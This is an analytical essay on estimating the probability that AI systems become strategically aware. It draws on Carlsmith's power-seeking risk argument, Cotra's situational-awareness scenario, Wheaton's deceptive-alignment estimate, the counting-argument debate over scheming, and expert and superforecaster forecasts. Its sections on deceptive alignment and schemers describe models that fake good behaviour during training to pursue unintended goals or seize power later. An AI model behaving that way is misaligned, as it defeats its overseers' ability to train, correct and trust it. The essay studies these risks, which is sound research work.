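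Filtering also affects only what a system learns in training. A deployed system with a web browser can look up what its developer removed, and one that answers a company's email will receive some of it in attachments. So a filtered system might lack part of strategic awareness when training ends and have it a month later. Filtering therefore matters more to an estimate of awareness at release than to an estimate of awareness during the first year of use.

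### Understanding that nobody asked for

Strategic awareness may arise as a by-product of training a system to do something else. Training changes a network in whatever way improves its score. If a broad model of the world and an ability to plan would improve the score, strong enough training may produce them, even if the developer neither wants nor notices them. Carlsmith applies this to predicting text, which doesn't seem to require planning. A system that got good enough at it might be internally making and carrying out plans based on a detailed picture of the real world.

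Cotra explains how predicting text could produce at least the picture. A model can rely on crude statistics about language if it only has to be fairly good at predicting many kinds of text, and it can memorise every example it sees if it only has to predict wedding announcements in *The New York Times*. But to predict many kinds of text very accurately, crude statistics aren't good enough and there is too much to memorise, so it becomes more efficient to learn some underlying principles, such as how causes produce effects and how people think. For example, someone predicting the next line in the transcript of a hostage negotiation will do much better if they understand what each side can threaten to do.

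Human evolution is a famous precedent. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, on the fact that natural selection doesn't plan and favours only reproduction, yet it produced humans, who plan all the time. This shows that such a process can produce planners, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens, because natural selection also produced millions of species that don't plan in anything like the way humans do.

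The likelihood of by-products depends on how strongly training favors behavior that earns the most reward. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls the room training leaves for lower-reward behavior "slack." A financial firm that immediately fires anyone whose profits fall behind, for example, has little slack. If training leaves a lot of slack, a system can get by on shallow habits that work well enough. Carlsmith tentatively thought that pretraining leaves less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows it. If he is right, a broad picture of the world is a more predictable by-product than planning, because that picture comes mostly from pretraining.

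The arguments from usefulness and from by-products overlap, so an estimator should be careful not to count the same consideration twice. Carlsmith notes that the more useful planning and broad models of the world are, the more likely they are to arise as by-products. If understanding power doesn't help with a task, training on that task is unlikely to produce it. Anyone who comes to doubt the argument from usefulness should therefore also trust the argument from by-products less.

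### Knowledge without planning

The arguments from training text and from by-products both give stronger support for claims about what a system will know than for claims about how it will use that knowledge. Carlsmith's definition also requires the system to plan with that knowledge.

In 2023, doubt about planning was a serious reason for a low estimate. Hadshar found limited evidence that AI systems persistently pursued goals. One of the six AI researchers she interviewed said that goal-directedness might come less naturally to language models than to systems trained by reinforcement learning. That researcher thought language models can simulate deliberate planning to the extent that they can simulate people, but was very unsure how goal-directed AI systems would become. Another saw a clear trend toward autonomous systems. All six worked on existential risk from AI and none was a sceptic,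 so their views may not be typical of AI researchers.

Developers have since worked hard to build systems that plan with what they know, because customers want systems that finish tasks. They can do this without changing the weights, as in the earlier example of a programmer's loop. The objection is therefore much weaker against a whole product than against a bare language model.

This reason for a lower credence still deserves some weight, because a system might plan with a worse picture of the world than the one it can describe. Suppose a system can explain trade sanctions very well, but when asked to find the cheapest supplier of steel pipes, it picks a company that sanctions forbid its user to pay. It had the knowledge but didn't apply it, as people often don't. If this happens often, the system's plans don't reflect what it knows about power.

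An estimator can deal with this by splitting the estimate in two. David might put 95% on at least one public system understanding power well enough by a certain date and, if any do, 85% on at least one of them also using that understanding to plan. His credence in strategic awareness would then be 95% × 85%, or about 81%. Most of his doubt would be about use, so he would learn more from watching systems do ordinary work than from testing them again on politics.

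### Awareness before the end of training

Cotra expects a very capable system to be highly situationally aware before anyone deploys it. She describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict what happens next in many different situations. Magma then trains it by reinforcement learning on many difficult tasks, and much of the reward comes from people who rate its work.

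Her broad definition of situational awareness includes a system's understanding of how its actions affect the outside world and where it stands in relation to others who may have power over it. This makes it closer to strategic awareness than Hadshar's definition, which covers only whether a system knows that it is an AI and can tell training from deployment.

Cotra thinks of situational awareness as a spectrum. Non-player characters in video games are at the bottom, and show no sign of knowing that anything exists outside the game. GPT-3 was a little higher. It had some information about language models and OpenAI, but it couldn't consistently predict text that described its own training. Mice probably understand that humans control their surroundings, and dogs know that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Schoolchildren make more sophisticated inferences about their teachers.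 Alex, Cotra's hypothetical AI, would be higher still, like a young lawyer who knows that how much they drink with colleagues after work will affect whether they make partner.

Alex could work out its situation without brilliant insight, because its training would be full of clues. The ratings would show what people want, what they fail to notice and what biases they have. The people who train Alex would probably teach it that it is an AI, since this would make it a better assistant. It would learn to do machine learning research, which involves designing systems much like itself, and it could read about how developers train such systems. Cotra thinks Alex would find it as obvious that it is a machine learning model as that dropped objects fall.

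All of this assumes that Alex is extremely capable. Cotra assumed that Magma would try to build the most powerful model it could, that its training method would work well enough to automate science, and that it would take only basic precautions against a takeover. She made the first and third assumptions to simplify the discussion, not because she believed them. She thought the most likely future was one where progress is slower, models are more specialised, and companies train them continuously for years, with no real line between deploying one model and training the next. Her argument therefore supports a high credence that a system able to automate science would be aware when it was deployed. It gives much less support for conclusions about weaker systems, and it doesn't address when a system like Alex will exist.

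In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith separates two kinds of information that a situationally aware model would have. General information is about the world, including how machine learning works. Self-locating information is about the model's own place in that world, such as which model it is, who is training it and when. He thinks it very plausible that even models somewhat better than humans will absorb huge amounts of general information. He also expects many advanced systems to have self-locating information by default, but is less sure of this.

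His doubts come partly from GPT-4, which was new at the time. It would say that it was GPT-4 and that OpenAI had trained it, but it may only have memorised these answers. If it wasn't situationally aware, it still did a lot of sophisticated work, and perhaps its successors could do the same without situational awareness. But he was wary of dismissing what it said. He thinks that if a model uses a fact about itself as seamlessly and coherently as someone who understood it would, we should assume by default that the model understands it too.

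In a footnote, Carlsmith illustrates the difference between reading about oneself and knowing about oneself. He tells any language model predicting the text that it is being trained at OpenAI, on a particular server. The details are invented, and a model being trained at Google would read the same sentence. Carlsmith admits that it is unclear what a model should conclude from it.

Strategic awareness depends mostly on general information, which is the kind Carlsmith is more confident about. A model can know what money, armies and laws do without knowing its own name. It needs some self-locating information to answer the question about being turned off, since it must know that it is something people can turn off, but it doesn't need to know the date or which server it is on. So a reason to expect situational awareness in this broad sense is usually at least as good a reason to expect a system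 to understand power. Doubts about whether a model has self-locating information are only weak reasons to doubt that it understands power.

### Why Wheaton's figure of less than 1% is about something else

An argument by Wheaton, also from 2023, puts the probability of deceptive alignment, rather than strategic awareness, at less than 1%. Here, a model is deceptively aligned if it has a goal that its developers didn't intend and behaves well during training so that it can pursue the goal later. The estimate assumes that developers train transformative AI roughly as they trained GPT-4 and take no special measures against deception.

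On Wheaton's account, a deceptively aligned model needs four things:

- It pursues goals.
- Its goals extend beyond the current episode of training.
- It understands the goal that its developers intend.
- It is situationally aware, meaning that it knows it is a model in training and that its behavior now affects how training will change it.

*Scheming AIs* covers a similar list, though Carlsmith notes that he assumes from the start that AIs pursue goals, while Wheaton treats this as a separate requirement.

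Wheaton's argument relies on the order in which a model acquires these things. During pretraining, a model already learns what it means to follow instructions and respect ethical limits. Developers can then tell it in plain language what they want, so it already understands the intended goal when later training starts to give it goals. Whenever an unintended goal leads to worse behavior, training pushes the model toward the intended one. Goals that extend beyond an episode should come late if they come at all, because training improves the model's performance on its current tasks and doesn't reward it for anything that happens afterward. The model would therefore already want what its developers want by the time it could deceive anyone.

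Wheaton argues against early situational awareness. Almost nothing on the internet indicates to a model that it is in training, so knowing this wouldn't help it predict the next word. Training also wouldn't produce awareness for the sake of deception, because awareness makes deception worthwhile only if the model already has long-term goals. This is a reasonable argument about pretraining, but Cotra's clues mostly come later, when the model works with people and learns to be a good assistant, and awareness is useful there for reasons unrelated to deception. Wheaton can accept this, because the argument allows a model to become fully aware of its situation as long as it acquires the right goal first.

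Wheaton's argument gives even less reason to doubt strategic awareness. The model it describes comes out of pretraining with a good understanding of language, instructions and human ethics, and would presumably also understand money and law.

We can infer little about the probability of situational awareness from Wheaton's 1% for deceptive alignment. Dana might put 97% on a model being situationally aware and 1% on deceptive alignment if it is, which gives a 0.97% probability of deceptive alignment. Erik might put 2% on awareness and 40% on deceptive alignment if the model is aware, which gives 0.8%. Both roughly agree with Wheaton's figure, but they disagree almost completely about awareness. Since deceptive alignment requires situational awareness, its probability can be no higher than the probability of awareness, but it can be far lower.

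In Carlsmith's argument, Wheaton's reasoning belongs with the premises about whether systems would seek power in unintended ways. Even there it covers only one route, because Wheaton sets aside models that manipulate people to get more reward. If someone's credence in strategic awareness should be 90% and they use Wheaton's 1%, their final estimate of the risk will be 90 times too low.

### The reasons compared

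The table below rates the reasons as they apply to a claim about whole products, which requires at least one widely used or important system to be strategically aware. The ratings are rough judgements. Someone who thinks of AI mainly as a collection of narrow tools would give the second and fifth rows more weight.

| Reason | Effect on the estimate | Strength | Version of the claim it bears on most |
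|---|---|---|---|
| Business, military and research work needs a picture of power | Raises it | Strong | Built and deployed |
| Specialised systems could do the work | Lowers it | Weak for "at least one system", moderate for a typical system | Built |
| Suites of narrow modules could do the work | Lowers it | Weak, because the whole suite may be aware | Built and deployed |
| One general system may be cheaper than many narrow ones | Raises it | Moderate | Built |
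| Claims that a task requires a human ability have a poor record | Lowers it | Moderate, but weaker for tasks that allow little practice | Built |
| Developers may avoid awareness for safety or moral reasons | Lowers it | Weak | Built and deployed |
| Training text describes power | Raises it | Strong for understanding, silent on planning | Feasible and built |
| Developers could filter the training text | Lowers it | Weak for power in general, moderate for a system's own position | Built, and deployed at the moment of release |
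| Awareness may be a by-product of other training | Raises it | Moderate, and overlaps with usefulness | Feasible and built |
| A system may know about power without planning with it | Lowers it | Moderate for bare language models, weaker for products | Built and deployed |
| Training is full of clues about a system's situation | Raises it | Strong for systems that can automate science, weaker for others | Deployed |
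| A model may learn its intended goal first | No effect | None | None, because it concerns deceptive alignment |

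## Choosing a starting number

Two people could accept every rating in that table and still start from very different numbers. One might think the reasons for a high credence justify 85%, while the other gives more weight to the doubts about planning and starts at 40%. Several methods that look less arbitrary still produce answers ranging from 13% to 80% for the claim that at least one AI system on public sale will be strategically aware at the end of 2027.

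The starting number is a prior, so it should not reflect anything the estimator plans to count later as evidence. Someone who starts with a higher number because a chatbot answered a question about coups well, and then updates on that answer, has counted it twice.

### Equal shares

The simplest method is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. If a key is in one of twelve identical drawers, the chance that it is in the top one is 1/12. Similarly, AI systems either will or won't be strategically aware when they are deployed, so this method gives a probability of 1/2.

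With the drawers, it is obvious what to count. With strategic awareness, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities:

- A system may be unaware of power, understand it without using that understanding to plan, or use it. The last of these three has a probability of 1/3.
- Perhaps a system must understand money and computing power, understand how people would react to it, and use both kinds of understanding to plan. If each condition has a probability of 1/2 and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 1/8.
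- A system may be unaware, aware without wanting power, or aware and wanting it. Two of these three count as awareness, which gives 2/3.

The second division gives an answer of 1/8 if its conditions are independent. But a model learns about money and about people from much of the same text, so it will probably understand both or neither. If the first two conditions always go together, the answer is 1/4.

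More careful definitions don't always remove the problem. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Someone then draws a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

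The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is drawn. It is 1/3 if both ends are random points on the circle, 1/2 if the chord crosses a radius at a right angle at a random point, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each method treats different things as equally likely, and the question doesn't settle which to use because it leaves "random" undefined. Similarly, choosing a starting probability that an AI system is strategically aware requires knowing how training produces the system.

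### The dispute over counting arguments

AI researchers have debated a similar method for reasoning about AI goals. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* describes the "counting argument" that training will probably produce a schemer, a system that fakes good behavior to gain power later. The reasoning is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while a system that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific one, so there are "more" possible schemers.

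Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove something false. They describe a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers, so an astronomical number of functions fit all the examples, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should have memorised its examples and failed on new sums, but it learned to add.

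Belrose and Pope criticize the principle of indifference. They point out that it could make any event 50% likely, because "either it happens or it doesn't". They think it works for coins and dice only because people make them to behave that way. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replies that the essay counts the wrong things. He imagines a learner that sees some dots arranged in a line. Only one function draws the line, while many functions memorise the dots and do something arbitrary everywhere else. But a huge number of different programs draw the same line, since a programmer can add any number of useless comments to the shortest one. A program that memorises the dots needs much of its length to store them, which leaves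 less room for such variation. Counting programs instead of functions therefore favours simple rules, and correctly predicts that the learner will find the line. The essay's defenders answered that they saw no reason to expect reasoning about idealised computer programs to apply to neural networks.

Another reply is that Carlsmith didn't endorse the strict argument, because he thought training might favour one kind of system over another. He gave more weight to a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope object that there also seem to be many ways to end up with a network that only memorises. This is a good objection to deriving a number from the looser argument, but not to taking the possibility of scheming seriously.

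Their own estimate of 0.1% needs separate support, because refuting an argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. They briefly give some reasons to think training disfavours schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it sees subtle signs that it could escape. Whether 0.1% is reasonable depends much more on these reasons than on the failure of the counting argument.

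*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a position in between. Its author accepts in the comments that counts are some evidence, but thinks they are weaker the less they have to do with how developers train systems. For example, hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, because most would produce blobs of brain, but evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. A commenter objects that friendly goals are rare on almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities. Even if that is true of goals, there is no similar agreement for strategic awareness, where the divisions above gave anything from 1/8 to 2/3.

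The lesson about training does apply to strategic awareness. A network with random weights would almost certainly produce gibberish, so counting possible networks would make strategic awareness look absurdly unlikely. It would make English grammar look just as unlikely, yet language models learn grammar easily. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay makes a similar point about deception. Counting is evidence against a network being able to deceive people or plan far ahead, but anyone discussing a powerful AI has already assumed that training overcame those odds.

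Someone estimating this probability should ask what training rewards. Many goals could produce the same good behavior in training, which is why people disagree so much about goals. But training does reward understanding, because a system that knows nothing about power will do worse at predicting a hostage negotiation or planning a product launch. Someone fully convinced by Belrose and Pope should give up the figures of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/8, but has no reason to lower their credence in strategic awareness.

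### Laplace's rule

A second method estimates the probability of an event from how often it has happened so far. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same each day, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any observations. Under these assumptions, after *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This equals the observed success rate after adding one success and one failure to the record.

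Suppose developers have released ten generations of AI models, none of them strategically aware. Laplace's rule gives a probability of (0 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/12, or about 8%, that the next generation will be. The chance that the next generation is not strategically aware is therefore 11/12. If it isn't, the chance for the one after that is 12/13, and so on up to 20/21 for the tenth. Multiplying these fractions gives an 11/21 chance that none of the next ten generations is strategically aware, and so a 10/21 chance, or about 48%, that at least one is.

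This is better than using the past frequency, which would be zero and would imply that success is impossible. But the ten failures are guesses, because nobody has run the two tests in the sample claim on ten generations of models. And anyone forecasting a first success has a record of only failures, whether success is a month or a century away.

The bigger problem is that successive generations of AI systems aren't repeated trials of the same thing. Suppose Maya tries to touch a high shelf on every birthday. She has failed ten times, so Laplace's rule gives her a 1/12 chance next year. If she is growing 6 centimetres a year, she will almost certainly reach the shelf next year if she missed by 2 centimetres this time, and almost certainly won't if she missed by 40. The rule gives 1/12 in both cases because it depends only on the number of failures. It also allows her to touch the shelf one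 year and fail the next, although once she is tall enough she will stay tall enough.

Developers have generally trained later generations of AI models with more computing power and better methods, so an early model's failure is weak evidence about a much more capable one. The margin by which the latest generation failed and the rate of improvement between generations would be more informative. An estimate of 1/12 would be far too low if the latest generation had only narrowly failed, and too high if ten generations had hardly improved.

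### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to fix another fault in Laplace's rule: it gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. He was estimating when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. If each year since AI research became a field in 1956 is a trial, Laplace's rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of developing AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Changing only the length of a trial changes the ten-year figure, to 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

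Davidson solves this by choosing the first-trial probability, *f*, separately. The chance of success per trial, *p*, is unknown, so he starts with a probability distribution over its possible values. In the simplest version, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻², where N = 1/*f*. The average value of *p* is then 1/N, or *f*. If *f* is 1/2, the exponent is zero and every value has equal weight, as in Laplace's rule.

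For any given *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Multiplying the starting weights by this gives weights proportional to (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁺ⁿ⁻². This is the same formula with N + *n* in place of N, so after *n* failures the expected chance of success per trial is

1/(N + *n*) = 1/(1/*f* + *n*).

Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller's first-trial probability of rain was 1/2, the ten dry days reduce it to 1/12. If it was 1/50, they reduce it only to 1/60, because a traveller who already expected dry weather learns little from seeing it.

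The formula assumes that the starting belief has the weight of one imaginary success. Davidson also tried other weights. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the expected chance of success to 1/1,100 with a weight of a tenth of a success, and to 1/110 with a weight of ten successes. He thought the first drop was much too large and the second much too small, and preferred a weight between a half and one.

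His central first-trial probability for AGI was 1/300 per year. The 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020 lower it to 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He got higher figures when he counted trials by the amount of research done (8%) or the computing power used to develop AI systems (15%), because both were growing quickly, so each year contained more trials. After combining these approaches and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036. Other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

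A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2022, called the method "useless", arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial for AGI, let alone to give that trial a sensible probability. Another commenter, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced the work, pointed out that the same prior should then apply to similar technologies, such as mind reading. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that a first-trial probability above about 1/100 would be suspicious because applying it to every transformative technology that scientists are working on would predict too many successes.

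Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He compared his method with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his. The gap narrowed because the models included no assumption about how many steps were left, so there could have been only one.

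Someone estimating strategic awareness usually knows something about how many steps are left. Language models can already describe the effects of power, and companies already sell products that plan. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, and he admits that some people consider it the most important evidence. His method is therefore less useful for strategic awareness in 2026 than for a distant goal that nobody knows how to reach.

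Suppose three more generations of models come out by the end of 2027, after ten failures. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1), where *n* is the number of failures so far and *f* is the probability of success assigned to the first trial before any results were known. If *f* is 1/10, which is equivalent to initially giving even odds of success within nine generations, the chance is 3/22, or 14%. Laplace's rule (*f* = 1/2) gives 21%, and a more sceptical *f* of 1/50 gives 5%.

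### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a base rate for it. Davidson used four to choose his first-trial probability. Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build suggested 1/300 to 1/50 a year, famous unsolved mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170, and technologies that transformed work and society suggested less than 1/130. He used the fourth class, technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, to set the cap of about 1/100. The conjectures had the best data, but he considered them the least informative class because proving a theorem is not much like developing AGI.

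The choice of reference class makes an even bigger difference for strategic awareness. One candidate is software that plans. Carlsmith counted AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars as agentic planners. None of them seems to plan with a broad enough model of the world to be strategically aware. Laplace's rule with no successes in four cases gives 1/6, or 17%. But the three game-playing systems come from one company and work in similar ways, so they could be counted as one case. That leaves no successes in two cases, which gives 25%. If every chess program and satellite navigation device also counts, the estimate is close to zero.

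Using animals as the reference class gives even more extreme estimates. Carlsmith notes that it is often unclear how much an animal models the world or plans, but probably only humans understand power as broadly as his definition requires. That is less than one in a million animal species. But most animals have little in common with an AI system that drafts contracts. If the class includes only species that can hold a conversation, humans are the one case and the one success, so Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%.

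Abilities that language models gained as developers made them larger seem more relevant, because strategic awareness would have to come from similar training. Suppose Farah lists eight abilities that sceptics in 2020 said language models lacked, and finds that models now have seven of them. She treats strategic awareness as a ninth, and Laplace's rule gives (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80%. Her list is probably biased, though, because people talk more about abilities that models surprisingly gained than about those they still lack. If she has forgotten another eight that no model has, the figure is (7 + 1)/(16 + 2), or 44%. Davidson worried about the same bias in his list of successful scientific fields, and adjusted one of his estimates for it.

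This is called the reference-class problem. A new AI system belongs to all of these classes at once, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which one to use. The best guide is whether the cases in a class had causes similar to the new system's. Software that plans resembles the new system in its planning but wasn't trained on the same text. Talking species also use language, but they learned it in a different way. Farah's class shares the text and much of the training, so it deserves the most weight, even though it is harder to compile fairly than a list of game-playing programs.

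### Direct judgement and Carlsmith's floor

The remaining method is to consider all the reasons together and choose a number that seems right. Carlsmith made this kind of judgement about AI progress when he put 65% on APS systems being feasible by 2070. He took several other forecasts into account. Cotra's model, which compares AI systems with the human brain, gave a probability of more than 65% that AI would transform the world by 2070. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the first AGI was 2038.

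Carlsmith said he could imagine going somewhat lower than 65%, but that anything below about 10% seemed "weirdly confident". He also denied that the difficulty of such forecasts is a reason to assume a very low probability. He is right on this point, because someone who gives these systems a 5% chance of becoming feasible is 95% confident that half a century of research will fail to produce them, which is also a bold forecast.

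Difficulty alone can't justify a floor of 10%, though. The exact year in which APS systems will become feasible is also very hard to forecast, but giving each of the twenty years from 2031 to 2050 a probability of at least 10% would bring the total to at least 200%. Any floor needs evidence about the particular claim.

Most of the evidence Carlsmith lists supports a floor of 10%, but some of it does not. In a 2017 survey, the median expert's probability that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. But when the question was about the full automation of labour, the median was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith thought these answers too inconsistent to deserve much weight. He also cites Davidson's report as a basis for his view, and Davidson's low-end estimate was a 5% chance of AGI by 2100. An APS system can fall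 well short of full automation or AGI, so neither figure contradicts the floor, but they do show that a thoughtful person could start below 10% on a closely related question. The 10% floor is reasonable mainly because of the evidence of rapid progress in AI, which Davidson deliberately left out.

Since every APS system is a strategically aware planner, the floor also applies to the probability that such planners are feasible by 2070. But it doesn't apply to the probability that they are deployed by the end of 2027. Even if it did, it would rule out only the lowest estimates and wouldn't help anyone choose between 20% and 90%.

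Of these methods, only direct judgement can use every reason an estimator has. It is also the easiest to abuse, because someone can choose the number they want and find the reasons afterward. Splitting the claim into parts helps, because others can then see which part they disagree with.

### A prior for the sample claim

The sample claim is that at least one AI system on public sale at the end of 2027 will pass both tests. To set a prior for it, we can estimate the probability that at least one such system is strategically aware, then allow for errors in the tests. The last column below uses Clara's error rates (a 90% chance of a pass if at least one system is aware and a 5% chance if none is) and assumes that someone runs the tests.

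| Method | Inputs | At least one system is aware | At least one system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Aware or not | 50% | 48% |
| Equal shares | Unaware, knows, or uses | 33% | 33% |
| Equal shares | Three independent conditions | 13% | 16% |
| Laplace's rule | Ten failures, three more generations | 21% | 23% |
| Davidson's method | The same, with a first-trial probability of 1/10 | 14% | 17% |
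| Reference class | Four software planners, none aware | 17% | 19% |
| Reference class | Seven of eight doubted abilities gained | 80% | 73% |
| Direct judgement | 90% for understanding, 80% for use | 72% | 66% |

Direct judgement is the best choice here. The equal-shares figures depend on dividing the possibilities in ways unrelated to how developers train systems. Laplace's rule and Davidson's method treat each generation as another draw with the same chance, and the ten failures they use are guesses. The software planners in the table mostly learned from games, so they are poor evidence about systems that learned from human writing.

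The 90% is the probability that at least one public system will understand power about as well as working managers do. It is high mainly because of what training text contains, and the other 10% covers the chance that systems are badly wrong about some important form of power. The 80% is the probability that at least one system will use this understanding when it plans, given that any systems have it. It is lower because the training text gives less reason to expect that systems will use this understanding than that they will have it, but demand for systems that finish tasks keeps it fairly high.

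The product is 72%, but the judgements behind it are not that precise, so 70% is a better starting number. With Clara's error rates, the credence in the sample claim is then 70% × 90% + 30% × 5%, or about 65%. Farah's reference class is a useful check, because 70% lies between her 80% and the 44% she would get if she had forgotten many failures.

Neither the 90% nor the 80% should depend on how well current models do in tests of planning or knowledge of power. People who use these models every day may struggle to set that experience aside. One way to try is to imagine what number a colleague would give if they knew how developers train AI systems and what companies sell them for, but had never used one or read a test result.

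## Comparing the number with other people's estimates

The 70% figure is one person's credence that at least one AI system on public sale at the end of 2027 will be strategically aware, so it is worth checking against other people's estimates. The closest published estimates are for Carlsmith's first two premises, about the feasibility of APS systems by 2070 and the incentives to build them. Open Philanthropy collected these from about a dozen invited reviewers and 21 superforecasters. It didn't ask either group about strategic awareness alone, so we have to work out what their answers imply about it.

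### The invited reviewers

The reviewers read a draft of Carlsmith's report and answered Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Open Philanthropy admitted that the claims were imprecise, but asked for rough probabilities because it preferred them to words like "plausible". In a footnote, it suggested defining these probabilities by choices between bets. For example, if someone would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if Kanye West becomes the next president, they think West has less than a 10% chance.

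Reviewers could email or call Carlsmith as they read, so their answers weren't independent of his views. They also answered at different times. Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) gives his views as of July 2021, but Carlsmith didn't publish the last of the reviews until July 2023.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives, if feasible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
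| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 33% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 44% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | About 50% |
| Joseph Carlsmith (for comparison) | 65% | 80% | 52% |
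| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 59% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 69% |

A twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares, put 85% on feasibility but gave no separate figure for incentives.

Aschenbrenner and Thorstad reached similar products, 20% and 15%, for very different reasons. Aschenbrenner mostly doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. If they were, he considered strong incentives to build them as likely as Carlsmith did. Wallace and Garfinkel answered in the same way. Thorstad thought APS systems were more likely to be feasible than Carlsmith did, but doubted that anyone would have strong reasons to build them. Of the four, only Thorstad's answer suggests much doubt about the value of combining planning with strategic awareness, and he might have doubted only the value of planning.

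### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000 for the superforecasters' reviews. The superforecasters filled in nearly the same questionnaire in September 2022, each working alone. Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 as AI experts. Answers ranged from 5% to 91.5% for feasibility and from 20% to 100% for incentives. The 91.5% comes from the forecaster who used two definitions of strategic awareness. Good Judgment then collected a second set of forecasts, which it closed in May 2023.

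| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' aggregate, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
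| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The two rounds differed in method, participants and timing, as Carlsmith (2023) explained in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* After the first round, the superforecasters moved to a platform where they could question each other's views and revise their own, and other superforecasters joined them. The May 2023 figures are medians of everyone's last forecast. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds.

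We can't tell from the medians how much each of these changes mattered. The newcomers alone could have produced the whole rise in the median for the first premise. If four people who gave at least 80% had joined the original 21 and nobody had changed their mind, the median would have risen from 67.5% to 80%.

The superforecasters thought APS systems were more likely to exist than Carlsmith did, even though they put the overall risk at 1% and he put it at 5%. Their lower total comes entirely from the last three premises, which are about what happens after people build such systems.

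The same superforecasters put only 40% on AGI existing by 2070. Carlsmith points out that this is compatible with 80% for APS systems because the definitions differ, though he wonders whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap. Someone who held both credences would put at least 40% on APS systems being feasible by 2070 without AGI existing. They would therefore not think a system has to match humans at everything before it can understand power and plan with that understanding.

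### What the answers imply about strategic awareness

Carlsmith gave each of the three APS properties its own section in his report, but estimated their likelihood together. As with his 65%, anyone's answer to the first premise still sets a lower bound for strategic awareness, and the bound also holds for awareness given the other two properties:

P(APS systems feasible) = P(advanced planners feasible) × P(aware ones feasible, if advanced planners are).

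The first factor on the right can't exceed 100%, so the second must be at least as large as the left-hand side. Someone who gives 80% to APS systems being feasible must therefore give at least 80% to strategic awareness being feasible, given the other two properties. Their figure for awareness is 89% (80% / 90%) if they put 90% on advanced planners, and 100% if they put 80% on them.

This bound applies to each forecaster individually. The median in May 2023 was 80%, so at least half of the superforecasters gave 80% or more, and each of those estimates implies a probability of at least 80% for awareness.

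Low answers are much less informative. We can infer from Wallace's 10% only that his credence in awareness, given advanced planners, was at least 10%. He might have thought that any advanced planner would understand power, but that probably nobody would build one by 2070.

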